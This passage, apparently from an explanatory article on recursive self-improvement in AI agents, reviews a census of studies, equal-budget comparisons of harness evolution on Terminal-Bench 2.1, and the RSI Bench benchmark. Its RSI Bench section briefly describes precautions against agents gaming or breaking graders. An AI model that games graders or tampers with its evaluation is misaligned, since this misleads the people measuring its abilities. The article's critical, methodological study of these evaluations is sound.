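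Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some comparison, and 22 of those favour the new method. But most of these comparisons don't directly test whether the later improver is better than the earlier one. Seven compare a run in which the improver changes with one in which it stays fixed, as in the DGM study. Nine make other comparisons, such as one with a rival method. Three run a swap test without stating that the budgets were equal. The remaining four run swap tests with equal budgets. Three of these found the later improver better, and the fourth, on the Self-Taught Optimizer, had mixed results.

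The share that tested on tasks unused for selection is probably lower than 60%, because the AI assistant that first answered the census's questions about each study often made mistakes. Chen and colleagues revised the rules and had the assistant redo the affected answers, but nobody checked most of them individually. People checked a random sample that included 22 self-described recursive systems. Of those, only 45% tested on tasks unused for selection, and 14% evaluated two or more reruns. The figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable, because a separate coder examined all the improver comparisons without seeing the earlier answers. The two sets of answers agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases before Chen and colleagues settled the differences.

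The census can also miss relevant work that does not use the phrase. To check for this, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known self-improvement studies, 18 of them from outside their search. Five evaluated reruns, and only the Self-Taught Optimizer made the matched comparison, so the problem does not seem limited to papers that use the phrase. The counts cover only reported tests, and some researchers may have run others. More than half of the 173 papers appeared in September and October 2026, so some researchers may not yet have had time to repeat expensive runs.

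### Would more attempts have worked as well?

Even if the final agent is better on held-out tasks, the loop may have been a poor use of money. Researchers can check this with an equal-budget control, in which they spend the same amount on a simpler method, such as letting the original agent make more attempts at each task.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. They tested four methods, each with five attempts per task. The first made its attempts independently, and the second revised its answer four times. The third used the five rounds to develop one harness for all the tasks, and the fourth rewrote the harness separately for each task. The table shows average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

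| Method | Without access to the tests | With the tests, any of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6%, one attempt |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One evolving harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A new harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without the tests, the model chose one of its independent attempts, while the other methods used their last attempt or harness. In that setting, the evolving harness did slightly worse than the original. With the tests, its success rate reached 79.0%, but mostly because it had five chances at each task. With only one attempt per task, the best evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, about two tasks more than the original. Trying five times with the original harness would have worked better than evolving it.

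*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for two methods in which a small language model reflects on its answers and tries again. Both methods did worse than repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

These results do not rule out gains from longer runs. Wang and colleagues allowed only five rounds, compared with DGM's 80, and started from a harness that already solved two-thirds of the tasks. In long games, however, they found that rewriting the harness for each game beat revising the attempts by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unfamiliar rules, and by 11% on games from EdgeBench. They suggest that harness changes help in these games because the games are difficult, require the agent to adapt to unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback.

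A fair control also has to account for how long people will use the result. Suppose developing a better harness takes 800 attempts, after which it solves as many bugs with one attempt per bug as the old harness does with five. Over 200 new bugs, each method uses 1,000 attempts in total, including development. Beyond that, the new harness uses fewer. This holds only if the improvement carries over to new bugs, and Wang and colleagues found limited transfer to held-out tasks.

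The bug-fixing agent's developers could compare its final version with the original at the same cost per bug, with the same number of attempts and method of choosing among them. They could also rerun the loop with shuffled test results to check how much the search itself contributed. Any gain on the selection set in that rerun would come from picking lucky scores. Only 17 of the 90 studies in the census report a control of this kind.

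### RSI Bench

A benchmark of AI research tasks can measure some of the skills an improver needs without running a self-modification loop. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents such a benchmark from the company Scale; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data, designing models and building evaluators. For each task, the agent gets a working baseline, a validation script and up to 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. It can experiment freely before submitting a method, which the evaluators score on a hidden test.

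The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes:

score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline).

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's method solves 74%, the method has closed 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and a perfect result, so it scores 100 × 63/89, or about 71. Results below the baseline get negative scores, down to −100, and invalid submissions get 0. Each of 13 models made three attempts at every task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

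The benchmark includes several precautions against gaming. Before a task is accepted, agents try to break its grader, and a submission that changes nothing must be graded invalid. The grading environment receives only the finished submission, so changes an agent makes to its own workspace cannot affect the hidden test.

The 29.7% is measured against a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy or zero loss, which nobody can reach on some tasks. An agent could therefore find the best achievable method and still score far below 100, so the figure does not measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

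Yi and Gosai conclude from the results that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, because they hypothesize that it requires at least proficiency at such tasks. That is plausible for an AI system that would build its successor from scratch, but less convincing for an agent that changes only its own harness, which requires no skill at pre-training. A high score would not prove recursive self-improvement either, because the agent improves programs that the benchmark supplies, and nothing it produces becomes part of the agent that attempts the next task. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether an agent's gains accumulate or whether it gets better at improving itself.

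The benchmark could still be used for a swap test. Every agent starts each task from the same baseline with the same budget, so the developers of a self-modifying research agent could run its first and last versions on all 45 tasks. If the last version closed more of the gap, it would be better at improving other AI systems. To find out whether it was also better at improving itself, the developers would have to give both versions the agent's own code as the starting point.
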